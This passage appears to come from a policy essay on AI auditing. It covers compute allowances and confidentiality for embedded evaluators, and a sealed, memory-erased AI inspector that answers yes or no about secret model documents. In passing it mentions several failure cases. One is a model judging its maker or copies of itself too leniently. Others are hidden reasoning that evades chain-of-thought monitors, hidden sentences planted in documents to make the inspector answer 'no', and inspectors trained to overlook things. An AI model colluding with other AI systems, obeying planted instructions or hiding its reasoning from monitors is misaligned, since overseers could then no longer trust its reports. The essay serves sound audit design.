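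The credits are the easiest part to fix. The auditor could buy them at the market price, or the contract could set the whole year's allowance in advance so the developer can't reduce it after an unwelcome finding. The contract should also specify the model version and its safety filters, since OpenAI's filters hampered METR's work at first.

Confidentiality is less obvious but may matter more. An auditor who asks the developer's model to find every message about a certain failed test reveals what the auditor suspects. If the model runs on the developer's servers, or the auditor uses a company laptop, managers might read that request before the auditor interviews the staff. Embedded evaluators therefore need a workspace whose logs the company has promised not to read, and a way to find out if it breaks that promise.

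The model may also judge its maker or copies of itself too leniently, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done. The contract should therefore let the auditor plant known misconduct in the records and run an unrelated model on the developer's own computers for a second opinion.

### An inspector that reads everything and forgets it

Some records are too sensitive to show even to an embedded evaluator. For example, METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, yet it might need to know whether a new model can reason at length without writing its reasoning down. That ability would weaken any monitor that reads the chain of thought. An AI inspector could read the design documents, answer yes or no, and then be erased.

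Shumailov and colleagues (2025) develop the general idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*. In a classic problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers can solve this with mathematics alone, but their methods become impractical for large or complicated questions. Shumailov and colleagues propose that a capable model could instead act as a trusted third party. It would keep no memory between tasks, and strict rules would govern what it could receive and send out. They describe this as a research direction with limitations still to overcome.

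For METR's question, the procedure might run as follows:

1. METR and Anthropic agree on the inspector model, its instructions, the documents it will read and the answers it may give.
2. They load everything onto a sealed computer with no network connection. Special hardware can produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so both sides can check that nobody has swapped the model.
3. The inspector reads the documents, and a simple program outside it lets through only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
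4. The computer deletes the inspector's working memory and its copies of the documents.

Anthropic would have to trust that nothing else gets out. Limiting the answers to yes or no helps a great deal, since one such answer reveals very little. But 20 of them can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the agreement would also have to limit the number of questions. Anthropic would also have to trust that the documents are deleted, because a hidden copy would be far more useful to a rival than the answer.

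METR would have to trust the documents. Anthropic could supply the design of an older model or leave out a crucial file. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the code with that of the model customers use would help, but METR would need some access to the running system to do this. A document could also contain a hidden sentence telling the AI inspector to answer "no", much as web pages can carry hidden instructions for agents. Whoever trained the inspector might also have taught it to overlook certain things, which is a reason not to use Anthropic's own model as the inspector.

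Both sides would have to trust the hardware maker and the people with physical access to the machine. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from earlier hardware of this type. If the hardware did keep its contents secret, though, it would remove one of the problems METR had at OpenAI, because a competitor's model could read the records without the competitor learning anything. The competitor would need the same confidence in the hardware, because its own model would be on a machine in someone else's building.

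Even with a perfect seal, the inspector's answer could be wrong. Suppose the true answer is "yes" in 10 of 100 inspections. An inspector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate would give nine correct yeses and four or five wrong ones, so about a third of its accusations would be false. A reviewer would normally open the records to find out which, but the developer agreed to this inspection because nobody would open them.

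Erasure also destroys the working papers. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents needed to show the basis of their results, and a bare "no" from a deleted program might not satisfy that requirement. A better design would delete the inspector's memory but have the developer keep the original documents and METR keep their fingerprints. A court or a second auditor could then repeat the inspection on the same documents with a different model.

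An inspector of this kind is most promising for narrow questions whose answers someone could check later, about records the developer would never let a person see. For most other material, the Illinois law already offers a simpler method, in which a human auditor reads the documents on the developer's premises and leaves without a copy. The two methods could work together. If the inspector answered "yes" or "cannot tell", one named person, bound to secrecy and acceptable to both sides, could read the relevant documents and settle the question.
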